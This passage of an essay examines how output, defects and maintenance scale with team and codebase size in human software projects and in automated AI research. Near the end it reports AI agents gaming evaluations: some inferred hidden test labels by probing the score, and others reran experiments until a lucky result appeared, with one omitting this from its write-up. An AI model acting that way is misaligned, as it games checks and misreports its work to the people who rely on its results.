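| Same, without the significance filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Same, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The results depended somewhat on the choice of projects, but much more on the choice of method. Gut and Goldman found that the method of Sornette and colleagues kept only the periods in which the link between team size and output was statistically significant. A slope near zero rarely passes such a test, so this filter discarded low exponents and raised the average. They also found that the "commits" were actually counts of the files that each commit changed.

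The bias in the other method came from the start of each project. Developers often write a program privately and then upload it to GitHub, where months of earlier work appear as the output of a very small team. This makes small teams look more productive than they were. Leaving out the first 330 days of each project removed much of this effect.

The two methods initially disagreed by 99 percentage points on the share of projects in which output grew faster than the team. Correcting both methods and using all the projects reduced the gap to 49 points. Gut and Goldman did not test how the lengths of the time windows affected the results. I expect they explain much of the remaining gap, because a 295-day window counts many people who were absent for most of that time, while a five-day window counts only those active in those five days.

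### Larger samples

In *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019) studied a much larger sample of 2 million GitHub users and 4.7 million repositories. They counted pushes, which are uploads of one or more commits, during the first three months of each project. Members of two-person groups made about 15 pushes each on average, and members of ten-person groups made about 22. Total output grew as group size to the power 1.28, close to the exponent of 4/3 reported by Sornette and colleagues.

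The sample is huge, but almost all the groups in it are tiny. Only 0.006% had more than 20 members, and Murić and colleagues left those out. 26 groups had exactly 20. The gain in output from each extra person also shrank as groups grew, and the faster-than-proportional growth in output began to fade at around ten members.

One objection is that promising projects attract both more people and more committed ones. Murić and colleagues therefore compared the same person's work across several projects, and found that people made more pushes to the projects with more collaborators. This means large groups don't merely contain busier people, but people may still spend more time on the projects they care about, which may also be the ones that others want to join. The result shows where volunteers put their effort, not how much they get done in an hour.

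They also calculated an "effective" group size, which equals the number of members when everyone does the same amount of work and is smaller when a few people dominate. If one member of a ten-person group does 91% of the work and the others do 1% each, the effective size is about 1.65. For a given number of members, groups with a smaller effective size produced more. Gut and Goldman note that such groups resemble Brooks's proposed "surgical team", in which a few specialists make most of the changes and everyone else supports them.

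The 2022 study by Gote and colleagues is the most useful for teams of the size that matters to AI companies. Scholtes co-wrote it, so it is not neutral in the dispute, but its design avoids several of the earlier problems. Gote and colleagues sampled projects evenly across team sizes from 2 to 1,711, and measured output and team size over the same 42 weeks. They used eight measures of output, from commits to the complexity of the changed code. Output per person fell with team size on all eight, with exponents between −0.20 and −0.34.

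| Source | Output counted | People counted | *b* for total output | Output of a tenfold team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholtes and colleagues | Commits in a week | Everyone active in 295 days | 0.25 | × 1.8 |
| Gote and colleagues | Eight measures over 42 weeks | Everyone active in the same 42 weeks | 0.66 to 0.80 | × 4.6 to 6.3 |
| Murić and colleagues | Pushes in three months | Everyone active in the same three months, up to 20 people | 1.28 | × 19 |
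| Sornette and colleagues | Commits in five days | Everyone active in the same five days | 1.33 | × 21.5 |

The decline in output per person looks steeper when output is measured by code changed than by commits. Commits per person fell most slowly, at −0.20, while characters changed per person fell at −0.33. Developers in larger teams evidently made smaller commits, so a study that counts only commits will overestimate how productive large teams are.

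Gote and colleagues also fitted models that held constant how many colleagues' code each developer edited and how much of the edited code was someone else's. In those models, doubling the team cut output per person by 22% to 30%, compared with 13% to 21% without the adjustment. The larger figures are harder to interpret because a developer who writes more will also edit more people's code, so the adjustment may remove part of the output it is meant to explain.

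Team size alone explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in output per person, which varied by a factor of about 10,000 among small teams. Early uploads of existing code may also have made the decline in output per person look steeper than it was. Gut and Goldman found that trimming unusually large commits, as Gote and colleagues did, does not remove this bias. If the exponents held for a thousandfold increase in team size, total output would rise by a factor of about 95 to 250, but this extrapolates far beyond the data, in which the largest team had 1,711 people.

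### Teams that record their hours

None of the open-source studies could measure working time. Someone who contributes for one evening counts the same as someone who works on the project full-time, and large projects may simply attract more occasional contributors. Maillart and Sornette accept that hours at the computer would measure input more accurately, but researchers do not have that data.

Commercial records often include hours worked, and they too suggest that larger teams are less productive. In the ISBSG data, hours per function point rise with team size. Maxwell, Van Wassenhove and Dutta (1996) found that productivity fell significantly with team size in 99 European Space Agency projects. Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011) studied more than 4,000 industrial projects and concluded that doubling the team does not halve the time a project takes.

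Literature reviews describe a fairly modest effect of team size. According to Gut and Goldman, Duarte's review found a moderate negative influence, and a review by Chapetta and Travassos that started from 121 publications found a slight one. Gote and colleagues mention an estimate that commercial teams are most productive at nine people. In their own data, two of the eight measures had optimum team sizes, of 7 and 19, and the others had no clear optimum, so there is little reason to treat nine as a general rule.

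Commercial data have their own selection problem, because managers tend to give large teams to projects that are difficult, urgent or already in trouble. Such projects would probably take more hours per function point whatever the size of the team. The direction of the effect is fairly certain across these sources, but its size is not.

### The cost of editing other people's code

Individual changes can show how a team spent the lost time, which a falling average cannot. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer, 2019) introduces git2net, a program that traces each edited line back to the person who last wrote it. The paper applies it to six open-source projects, including Bitcoin and the Linux kernel, with more than 1.2 million commits by over 25,000 developers.

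For each commit, they divided the number of characters changed in existing code by the hours since the same developer's previous commit. They compared edits to the developer's own code with edits to other people's, and controlled for the complexity of the code, the number of files changed, the age of the edited lines, the developer's experience and differences between individual developers.

Developers were faster on their own code in all six projects. In Linux, they produced about 24 characters an hour on their own code and 19 on other people's, an advantage of 26%. The advantage was 14% in FFmpeg, a set of audio and video tools, and more than 100% in igraph, a library for analysing networks.

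These speeds are crude because the hours between two commits include meals, sleep and work on other things. Also, changing a few characters in a colleague's code may fix a serious fault but would count as low output. Even so, the effect went in the same direction in six very different projects after allowing for many other factors, which is decent evidence that unfamiliar code slows people down.

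Team size could affect output because a developer on a larger team is more likely to run into code that somebody else wrote. Maillart and Sornette report that Scholtes and colleagues found the steepest falls in output per person in projects where the number of colleagues whose code each developer had to build on grew fastest. This burden may be heavier in companies than in open-source projects. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer used git2net on a commercial program and found that each developer edited the code of four to eight colleagues in a year on average, compared with one or two in igraph.

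This mechanism is limited because the share of a developer's edits made to other people's code cannot exceed 100%. Going from editing only one's own code to editing only other people's would cut output by about 12% in FFmpeg, 21% in Linux and 56% in igraph. An exponent of −0.3 implies a larger fall, of 75% per person, when a team grows a hundredfold. Unfamiliar code can explain part of that fall, but the rest would need other causes, such as waiting for colleagues, duplicated work or members who contribute only occasionally.

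## How defects and maintenance grow with the code

Developers keep fixing defects in a program and adapting it to new uses long after they finish it. This matters for AI researchers, who mostly change existing code. The worry that maintenance becomes unmanageable combines three claims: larger programs contain more defects in total, larger modules contain more defects per line, and larger systems are harder to change.

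Total defects almost certainly grow with the code, since ten times as much code has ten times as many places to make a mistake. But this is the least important claim. If defect density (known defects per thousand lines) stays the same, ten times as many developers can fix the extra defects with the same workload each.

Constant defect density limits how much code a workforce of fixed size can support. In a hypothetical company of 100 developers, each can either write 10,000 lines a year or maintain 50,000 existing lines. Maintenance takes half their time at 2.5 million lines and all of it at 5 million, when the program stops growing. But a workforce 1,000 times as large could maintain 5 billion lines. So when maintenance is proportional to code size, it limits the code per developer, but the total can still grow with the workforce. Maintenance would grow faster than the code only if defect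 density rose with size or each repair took longer as the code grew.

### Defects per line in small and large modules

*Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) found fewer errors per line in longer modules, although one would expect more because long modules are harder to understand. It studied a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions, whose programmers filled in a form for each change over 33 months. The forms recorded 215 errors, in 96 of the 370 modules. Malaiya (2000) tabulates the error densities by module size. The last column below roughly estimates the errors per module by multiplying each density by the middle of its size band.

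| Executable lines in module | Modules | Errors per 1,000 lines | Errors per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 258 | 16.0 | 0.4 |
| 51–100 | 70 | 12.6 | 0.9 |
| 101–150 | 26 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| 151–200 | 13 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Over 200 | 3 | 6.4 | too few modules |

Other researchers found that defect density fell with size and then rose again, and concluded that modules have an optimal size. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) lists proposed optima including 83 statements or 225 lines for Ada, 400 lines for one kind of assembly code and 877 lines for Jovial. Such wide variation would be surprising if people made the fewest mistakes at one particular size.

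El-Emam and colleagues objected that these studies plotted a ratio against its own denominator. Density is faults divided by lines, so anything that changes the number of lines without changing the number of faults pushes density the other way. For example, suppose that four programmers write the same routine at different lengths and each makes two mistakes:

| Lines | Faults | Faults per 1,000 lines |
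|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 200 | 2 | 10 |
| 400 | 2 | 5 |

A plot of fault density against length would make the longest version look eight times as safe as the shortest, although all four have the same number of faults. Padding the short version to 400 lines would lower its fault density without removing any faults. El-Emam and colleagues show the same effect with data on smoking. Deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of packs smoked per day, but deaths divided by packs are highest among the lightest smokers, which makes light smoking look the most dangerous.

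They take the point slightly too far when they cite a simulation in which fault density always falls with size. Density would stay constant if faults grew in proportion to length, and would rise if they grew faster. The falling density in the satellite program does mean that faults grew more slowly than length, as the last column of the first table shows, but it can't establish that merging small modules would remove any faults.

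El-Emam and colleagues also tested whether faults jump once a module exceeds some threshold size. The software researcher Les Hatton had predicted such a jump, on the theory that a large module overflows the programmer's short-term memory. El-Emam's team studied two C++ systems with 83 and 174 classes (a class combines data with the code that works on it) and a Java word processor with 69. For each system, they compared two models, one in which the chance of a fault rises smoothly with size and one that includes a threshold. They found no threshold in any of the three systems, though samples this small could miss a modest one.

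Any count of known faults also depends on how hard people looked for them. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes a system in which almost all the faults found in testing were in modules that later had almost no faults in use. A high fault density before release may therefore reflect thorough testing.

### Faults in Linux as it grew

Chou, Yang and colleagues (2001) studied a much larger program, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system. In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, they ran automatic checkers over 21 versions released across seven years, looking for twelve kinds of mistake, such as using memory after releasing it. The checkers applied the same rules to all the code, so the counts did not depend on where people had happened to look.

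They divided errors by the number of places where each mistake could have occurred, rather than by length. On this measure, the largest quarter of functions had error rates two to six times those of the smallest quarter. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) repeated the analysis on version 2.4.1 with its own checkers and sorted functions more finely by size. The error rate rose from 0.49% in the shortest functions to 1.05% in those of 72 to 137 lines, then dropped to 0.77% in the longest. Larger functions do seem more error-prone in Linux, but the error rate doesn't rise steadily with size.

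Palix and colleagues then followed the kernel through another eight years of growth. Its faults had increased faster than its code in the 1990s, but this pattern did not continue:

| Versions | Growth in code | Growth in faults | Change in faults per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.4.1 (1994–2001) | more than 17 times | more than 33 times | roughly doubled |
| 2.6.0 to 3.0 (2003–2011) | 2.6 times | 1.125 times | fell by 57% |

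In the first period, faults grew roughly as the amount of code to the power 1.2. If that rule had held, the number of faults would have more than tripled by the end of the second period, but it rose by only an eighth.

Linux programmers introduced faults at a growing rate but removed them slightly faster. Chou and colleagues had found that drivers, the code that controls particular devices, had error rates up to seven times as high as those in the rest of the kernel. Palix and colleagues think this finding directed attention to drivers, whose fault rate later fell to the average. Fault density therefore depends on repair effort as well as code size, and in Linux that effort had to keep increasing. Both studies cover only simple mistakes that a checker can recognise, so design faults could have followed a different trend.

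### Who edits the code

Brooks argued that a company's organisation affects the quality of its software. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested this on Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand engineers. They studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the system, and used eight measures to describe the organisation behind each one, including how many engineers had edited the binary, how many of them had left the company, how many times it had been edited, and how far down the hierarchy its ownership lay.

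They used two-thirds of the binaries to fit a statistical model that predicted which ones would be prone to failure in the six months after release, and tested it on the remaining third. Over 50 random splits, an average of 87% of the binaries that the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it found 84% of all the failure-prone ones (its recall). They also compared the organisational measures with five more familiar kinds, this time across all the binaries:

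| Measures used to predict failures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Size and complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests exercise | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Faults found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The comparison somewhat favours the organisational model, which had eight inputs, while the model based on earlier faults had one. The model based on changes also used one of those eight, the number of edits. Large binaries probably have more engineers and more failures, so some of the organisational measures may partly reflect size. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the model based directly on size and complexity missed about a third of the failure-prone binaries.

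Nagappan and colleagues also counted how many people already knew the code they were changing. On average, 31 engineers worked on a binary inherited from an earlier version of Windows, and only two of them had worked on it for Windows Server 2003. A large codebase may therefore be fragile mainly because most of the people who edit it are new to it.

### Lehman's laws

The best-known claims that large systems become harder to change are Lehman's laws of software evolution. Manny Lehman, who first studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 with Laszlo Belady, proposed eight laws between 1974 and 1996 for programs that people use in the real world. Five of them are easy to compare with the Linux data that Palix and colleagues report:

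| Law | What it claims | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | A program must keep adapting or it becomes less useful | Fits: only 20% of the lines in version 2.6.0 stayed untouched until 3.0 |
| Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users | Fits: from 2 million lines in 2001 to over 9 million in 2011 |
| Conservation of familiarity | Growth per release stays level or declines | Fits poorly: yearly growth more than doubled after 2001 |
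| Increasing complexity | Complexity rises unless people work to reduce it | Line counts cannot test it |
| Declining quality | Quality falls unless people rigorously maintain the program | Faults per line fell, which the "unless" permits |

The sceptic needs the laws of increasing complexity and declining quality, under which software gets more complex and its quality falls unless people do enough maintenance. That condition makes both laws hard to refute, because whenever quality holds up, a defender can say that people did enough maintenance. The laws would be more useful if they specified how much maintenance is enough.

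Wladyslaw Turski, who worked with Lehman's data, proposed a model in which each release adds an amount of code inversely proportional to the square of the program's current size. A program twice as large therefore grows a quarter as fast for the same effort, and size increases as the cube root of the number of releases. Under this model, Linux's growth per release would have fallen about twentyfold as the kernel went from 2 million to 9 million lines over a decade. Instead, the kernel added an average of at least 0.7 million lines a year in that decade, up from at most about 0.3 million a year before. Linux also gained developers, which hides some of any penalty for size, but under the model it would have needed about 20 times the effort just to keep growth steady.

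Linux may be an unusually favourable case because drivers make up more than half of it. A driver for a new device relies on the rest of the kernel but seldom forces changes in other drivers, so the kernel can gain a million lines without its parts becoming much more interdependent. The separation is incomplete, because developers who change the kernel's internal interfaces must also update the drivers that use them. The satellite program shows a similar separation on a small scale. Basili and Perricone found that programmers could correct 89% of its errors by changing a single module. A system of the same size would be much harder to maintain if most repairs affected many modules. Neither case shows how much longer a typical change takes as a system grows, which is what matters most for an AI researcher.

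### Machine-learning systems

Machine learning can undermine the separation between modules. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues described maintenance problems they had met at Google. (Technical debt is the future cost of shortcuts that save time now.) They estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code, and that the rest would mainly connect general-purpose packages to each other and to the data.

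The central problem is that a model mixes all its inputs, so adding an input, removing one or changing how it is measured may change the best weights for all the others. Sculley and colleagues give the example of an input that has always been slightly wrong. The model has learned to compensate, so when another team corrects the input, the model's predictions get worse. Neither team has made a programming mistake, and the program continues to run. Ordinary tools that list which functions call each other cannot easily trace which models depend on a particular quirk in the data.

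Old experiments also make the code harder to test. Researchers often try an idea by adding an optional branch to the main program, then leave the branch in place afterwards. Ten branches that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and 20 allow about a million, so nobody can test them all. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

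In research, silent errors are probably more harmful than crashes. Suppose a new training method would cut the computation needed by 5%, but a coding mistake makes the program read some training examples twice, which wastes about 5%. The experiment finishes normally and shows no gain, so the researcher abandons a good idea. If the program had crashed, the researcher would have fixed the mistake within hours. Consistent with this concern, Palix and colleagues found that faults in Linux remained in the code for two and a half to three years on average, but the kinds most likely to have a visible effect remained for as little as one year.

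Sculley and colleagues described their experience and did not measure how any of these problems grow with the size of a system. They also wrote before large language models, about products in which many models and teams shared changing streams of data. A company that trains one large model from a fixed data set avoids some of these problems, and researchers can delete old branches if they have time, but silent errors are still hard to notice.

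### Finding a fault by repeated halving

*Coding Intelligence Asymptotics* (2025), a short essay, argues however that a capable programmer should be able to manage even enormous codebases. It compares finding a fault to a binary search. The programmer runs a test that shows which half of the code contains the fault, then repeats the process on that half. Each test halves the code left to search, so the number of tests grows as log(*N*), where *N* is the number of lines.

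Finding one fault takes about 20 tests in a million lines of code and about 30 in a billion, an increase of 50%. If defect density stays constant, the larger program also has 1,000 times as many faults, so finding them all takes about 1,500 times as many tests. That is 1.5 times as many tests per line, a somewhat smaller increase than the doubling in total cost per line that COCOMO II's middle ratings imply.

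The search relies on a test that reliably identifies the guilty half, and some faults do not allow one:

- *Interacting faults.* If a failure needs two pieces of code that are in different halves, neither half fails alone. The essay replies that searching for combinations of a fixed number of lines still takes time proportional to log(*N*). A million lines contain about 500 billion pairs, which 39 halvings would reduce to one. But each test would have to rule out half of the remaining pairs, and programs rarely run with arbitrary pieces missing.
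- *Intermittent faults.* If a fault shows itself in one run out of ten, a single clean run proves little. About 57 clean runs are needed to clear a piece of code with enough confidence that 20 such decisions in a row will probably all be right. The search could then take over 1,100 runs instead of 20. The cost still grows slowly with *N*, but from a much higher starting point.
- *Silent faults.* Nobody starts a search without knowing that something is wrong. Even then, the test may be a training run whose result varies by chance more than the fault changes it.

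Long tests also slow the search. If each test takes three days of training, 20 in a row take two months. A company could finish the search in two rounds by splitting a million lines into 1,000 parts and testing them all at once, but that would require about 100 times as many tests and therefore much more experiment compute. Tests of the whole program may also slow down as the program grows. The essay suggests that compilation, the translation of code into a form the machine can run, may become the limiting factor.

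Finding a fault is also only part of maintenance. The programmer must then repair it without breaking anything else, and must understand what the program ought to do. Halving helps with neither task. The log(*N*) argument is therefore a reason to doubt that debugging time must grow explosively, but it gives little indication of how much work it takes to maintain a whole system.

### Machine-checked proofs

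Programmers could avoid some of this searching if they could prove that a fault is absent. In formal verification, a programmer states a property that the code must have and writes a mathematical proof that the code has it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. This used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would greatly reduce this work, because a language model's mistakes do little harm in a proof. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

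In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds unusual inputs to programs to make them crash. The proofs total 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

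The proofs show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply only to 239 test programs that call the libraries, to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not cover parts of a library that those test programs never reach, or differences between a real machine and the model. A library that always returned the wrong answer could also satisfy a proof that it never crashes.

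Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is more code than the Linux kernel contained after 20 years. Because Lean checks every proof, each theorem can rely on earlier ones without anyone rereading their proofs, which removes one reason why large programs are hard to extend. The task was unusually well suited to this, because the theorem was fixed in advance and no users would later change the requirements.

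Ordinary programs change, and a change to the code can invalidate its proofs, so proofs need maintenance too. They also depend on a correct statement of what the code should do. In the satellite program, 48% of errors came from requirements or specifications that were wrong or that programmers had misread. A proof would catch a mismatch between the code and a correct specification, but it would not catch an error in the specification itself.

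In AI research, proofs could help most with the supporting code. Claude might prove that a faster routine for multiplying matrices matches a slower one to within a stated error, or that a data loader never reads the same example twice, which would prevent the silent error described above. No one has a formal specification for "this training method produces a more capable model", so researchers still have to test that claim by experiment.

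## Which causes of these patterns apply to AI researchers

Human teams lose output for several reasons at once, and records of finished projects rarely separate them. The months a newcomer spends learning come from human limits, but the wait for a training run's result comes from the work itself, so AI researchers would face it too.

### Newcomers, leavers and memory

Brooks's law depends on newcomers who take up their colleagues' time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that a new AI instance can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context (the text it is working from) as an existing one. In the earlier example, five extra developers brought no benefit to a team of ten with three months of work left. Five copies that needed no help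 from colleagues to get started would cut the remaining time to two months. Trammell adds that AI models will presumably not leave to start a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do.

But an agent's context normally disappears when its session ends, so each new session has to learn the system as a new hire would. The programmer Wes McKinney, who runs many coding agents in parallel, describes them as a team with "no persistent memory and no shared understanding" of the system they are building.

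Written records can make up for much of this. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) discarded each agent's conversation after every step and gave the next agent a fresh summary of what it needed. Their system beat three others on every task, including two whose agents kept long-running sessions. But these were optimisation tasks with automatic scoring, so the code and its score held most of what the next agent needed to know. If nobody writes down the reasons for a design, they are lost when the session ends, just as they are when an engineer resigns.

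People and agents can both remember only part of a large program. An agent reads unfamiliar code much faster than a person does, which should reduce the effort of editing other people's work. Yet McKinney's agents began to struggle when two of his new projects neared 100,000 lines, and his colleagues saw more trouble in codebases of over a million lines. He acknowledges that these problems may seem outdated in two years.

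### What copies know about one another

People can pass on only a little of what they know, and slowly, whereas agents can hand over code, experiment logs and even trained models. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs (the chips that train AI models), turned a raw language model into a general assistant. Ideas and partly trained models moved between the agents within hours. After hour 21, every new best model combined the training of several agents.

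However, an agent that has read all the code still doesn't know what every other agent has learned or plans to do next, because code mostly records finished work. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, two agents started from the same program, built the same feature and got the same score. They then overlapped on the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it.

Keeping up with everyone also takes more reading as a team grows. If each agent writes a page of notes an hour and reads everyone else's, ten agents read 90 pages an hour in total and a thousand read 999,000. The total grows in the same way as Brooks's communication channels, though each message takes much less effort. Agents can avoid this growth as companies do, by dividing the work and passing on summaries. Zhang and colleagues had one coordinating agent assign experiments, and it used less than 0.6% of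 the tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

### Incentives

People in large teams may put in less effort, and they compete for credit and promotion. Copies of a model have no careers, and a company can give them all the same goal, but in practice they may pursue a high score instead.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. In five days the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weak labels. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. But some agents also worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Such behaviour adds coordination work, because somebody has to check each result before others build on it.

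### Shared blind spots

Copies that start from the same weights tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, all four agents settled on the same public collection of worked reasoning within an hour. They also shared an oversight, checking the format and length of their training data but rarely whether its answers were correct. The finished model still averaged 67.3 on the six main tests, compared with 66.5 for the official version from the raw model's developer, and the alternatives that the agents tried later scored lower. Even so, Zhou and colleagues considered the small number of different ideas the clearest remaining limit.

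In Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, the number that matters is *K*, the number of genuinely different lines of reasoning. Under their assumptions, the share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most

(1 − α)^K

where α measures how much each new line adds. At α = 0.3, sixteen independent agents would leave at most 0.3% of the uncertainty. Sixteen copies that amount to only two lines of reasoning could leave 49%. In their experiments, two different agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones. These were small models that voted or debated on benchmark questions, so the ratio of two to sixteen is unlikely to carry over to weeks of research.

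Copies of one model do not always converge on the same approach. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected up to eight copies through a shared memory and gave them questions that required searching the web. Each agent's accuracy levelled off at about five copies, but the agents continued to take different search paths, and their combined answers improved substantially with team size. A company can also assign each copy a different direction. Wen and colleagues' nine agents soon concentrated on a few approaches when left to choose, but stayed spread out and made faster progress when each was given its own starting direction.

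Mixing models has limited benefit because different models tend to make the same mistakes and find the same ideas. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models did so more often. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, even without internet access.

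Better models may find ideas that earlier models missed. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest with an image classifier, every run of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 settled on shortening the training schedule, while the newer Claude Fable introduced ideas that neither had found. Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. But training for results can also make them less varied. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for ideas that worked improved its average idea but not its best, because the model converged on simple ideas.

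### Waiting for results

Some tasks depend on other tasks, whoever does them. Ten experiments that take three days each, and that each depend on the previous result, take a month whether one researcher works on them or a million do. Trammell calls this the serial depth of experiments. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but shortening each one requires a technical advance such as faster chips.

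A company could avoid the delay by running every experiment that might be needed at the same time. If each of the ten experiments has two possible outcomes, it would finish in three days but run 1,023 experiments instead of ten.

Good judgement can shorten the sequence of experiments with fewer resources, because researchers don't need to run an experiment if they can predict its result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that each score would equal the previous one and the smallest error that random variation allows.

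### More workers and faster workers

A company with better software can run faster agents as well as more of them, but the evidence on team size concerns only the number of workers. If ten researchers become a hundred, the number of possible communication channels grows more than a hundredfold. If the same ten think, read and write ten times as fast, the number of channels stays the same and each meeting takes a tenth of the time. At a scaling exponent of 0.5, ten times as many people produce 3.2 times as much, whereas the original ten would produce ten times as much if they did *everything* ten times as fast.

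In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies this distinction to Anthropic. She explains that a tenfold uplift is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than turning each researcher into a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

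However, "everything" includes the experiments. If a researcher thinks for 4 hours and then waits 20 hours for a training run, thinking ten times as fast only shortens the cycle from 24 hours to 20.4. The researcher could use the wait to plan better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Claude Opus 5.0 think more while its experiments ran. It used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is compatible with no gain. Faster workers also write more code, so the evidence on program size and maintenance still applies.

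Agents are already fast at short tasks. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, an early comparison, found that they could generate and test solutions over ten times as fast as human experts. Companies can also buy more speed. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes engineers at the firm who like a service that runs 2.5 times as fast for 6 times the price. Six agents at normal speed would cost the same, but they would produce more than the one fast agent only if the scaling exponent were above about 0.51. A company whose agents coordinate badly would therefore do better to buy speed, at least until experiments take up most of the time.

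### How much of AI research is large-scale software

The NanoGPT speedrun needs very little code. Prime Intellect gave each agent a training script, a set of rules and eight GPUs. Most of the winning changes were to the optimizer, the part of the script that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of data. The best run closed 82% of the gap between the starting script and the human record.

The difference between good and weak models was how carefully they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change because of its own scaling bugs. Such mistakes come from programming but are unrelated to the size of the codebase.

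Frontier companies also depend on large shared systems that train models across many chips and serve them to users. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production training system, with Claude Sonnet 4.0. The best version improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They attributed this to a weak signal from the model rather than to the software, so it isn't evidence that a large codebase made a good idea fail. But they also warn that a production method must use the hardware efficiently and fit the existing infrastructure, which a small experiment doesn't test.

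Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, give another first-hand account. They write that an agent without a system to manage experiments spends hours debugging training infrastructure and rebuilds the same machinery each time. They therefore built a shared platform that runs jobs, evaluates models and stores the results. The agents wrote their own data and training programs on top of it.

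Many researchers can use a large platform without editing it, and most of their own programs can stay small. The platform still needs maintenance, and some improvements, such as a new way to divide a model among thousands of chips, require changing it.

Work on shared systems could become important as other work speeds up, even if it is a small share now. Suppose that 80% of the time behind an improvement goes to small experiments and 20% to changing shared systems. If automation makes the experiments 100 times as fast and the shared work 5 times as fast, the improvement arrives about 21 times as fast. Shared systems then take up 83% of the remaining time. The sceptic's premise that AI research is software work is only partly true today, but it could become truer as automation advances.

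### Two tests of research judgement

Poor judgement about which ideas to pursue can hold back research even when the code is short and the team small. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper.

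Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous estimate, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye accounted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance. Sol omitted this from its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably learned about SDPO in training, but neither matched the original. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several failed experiments. The difficulty therefore lay in implementing the idea as well as in thinking of it.

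The TasteVal results are more favourable. In each of its eight tasks, the model under test chooses experiments and interprets their results, while a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Their main measure is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. This ratio averaged 2.3 for Opus 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

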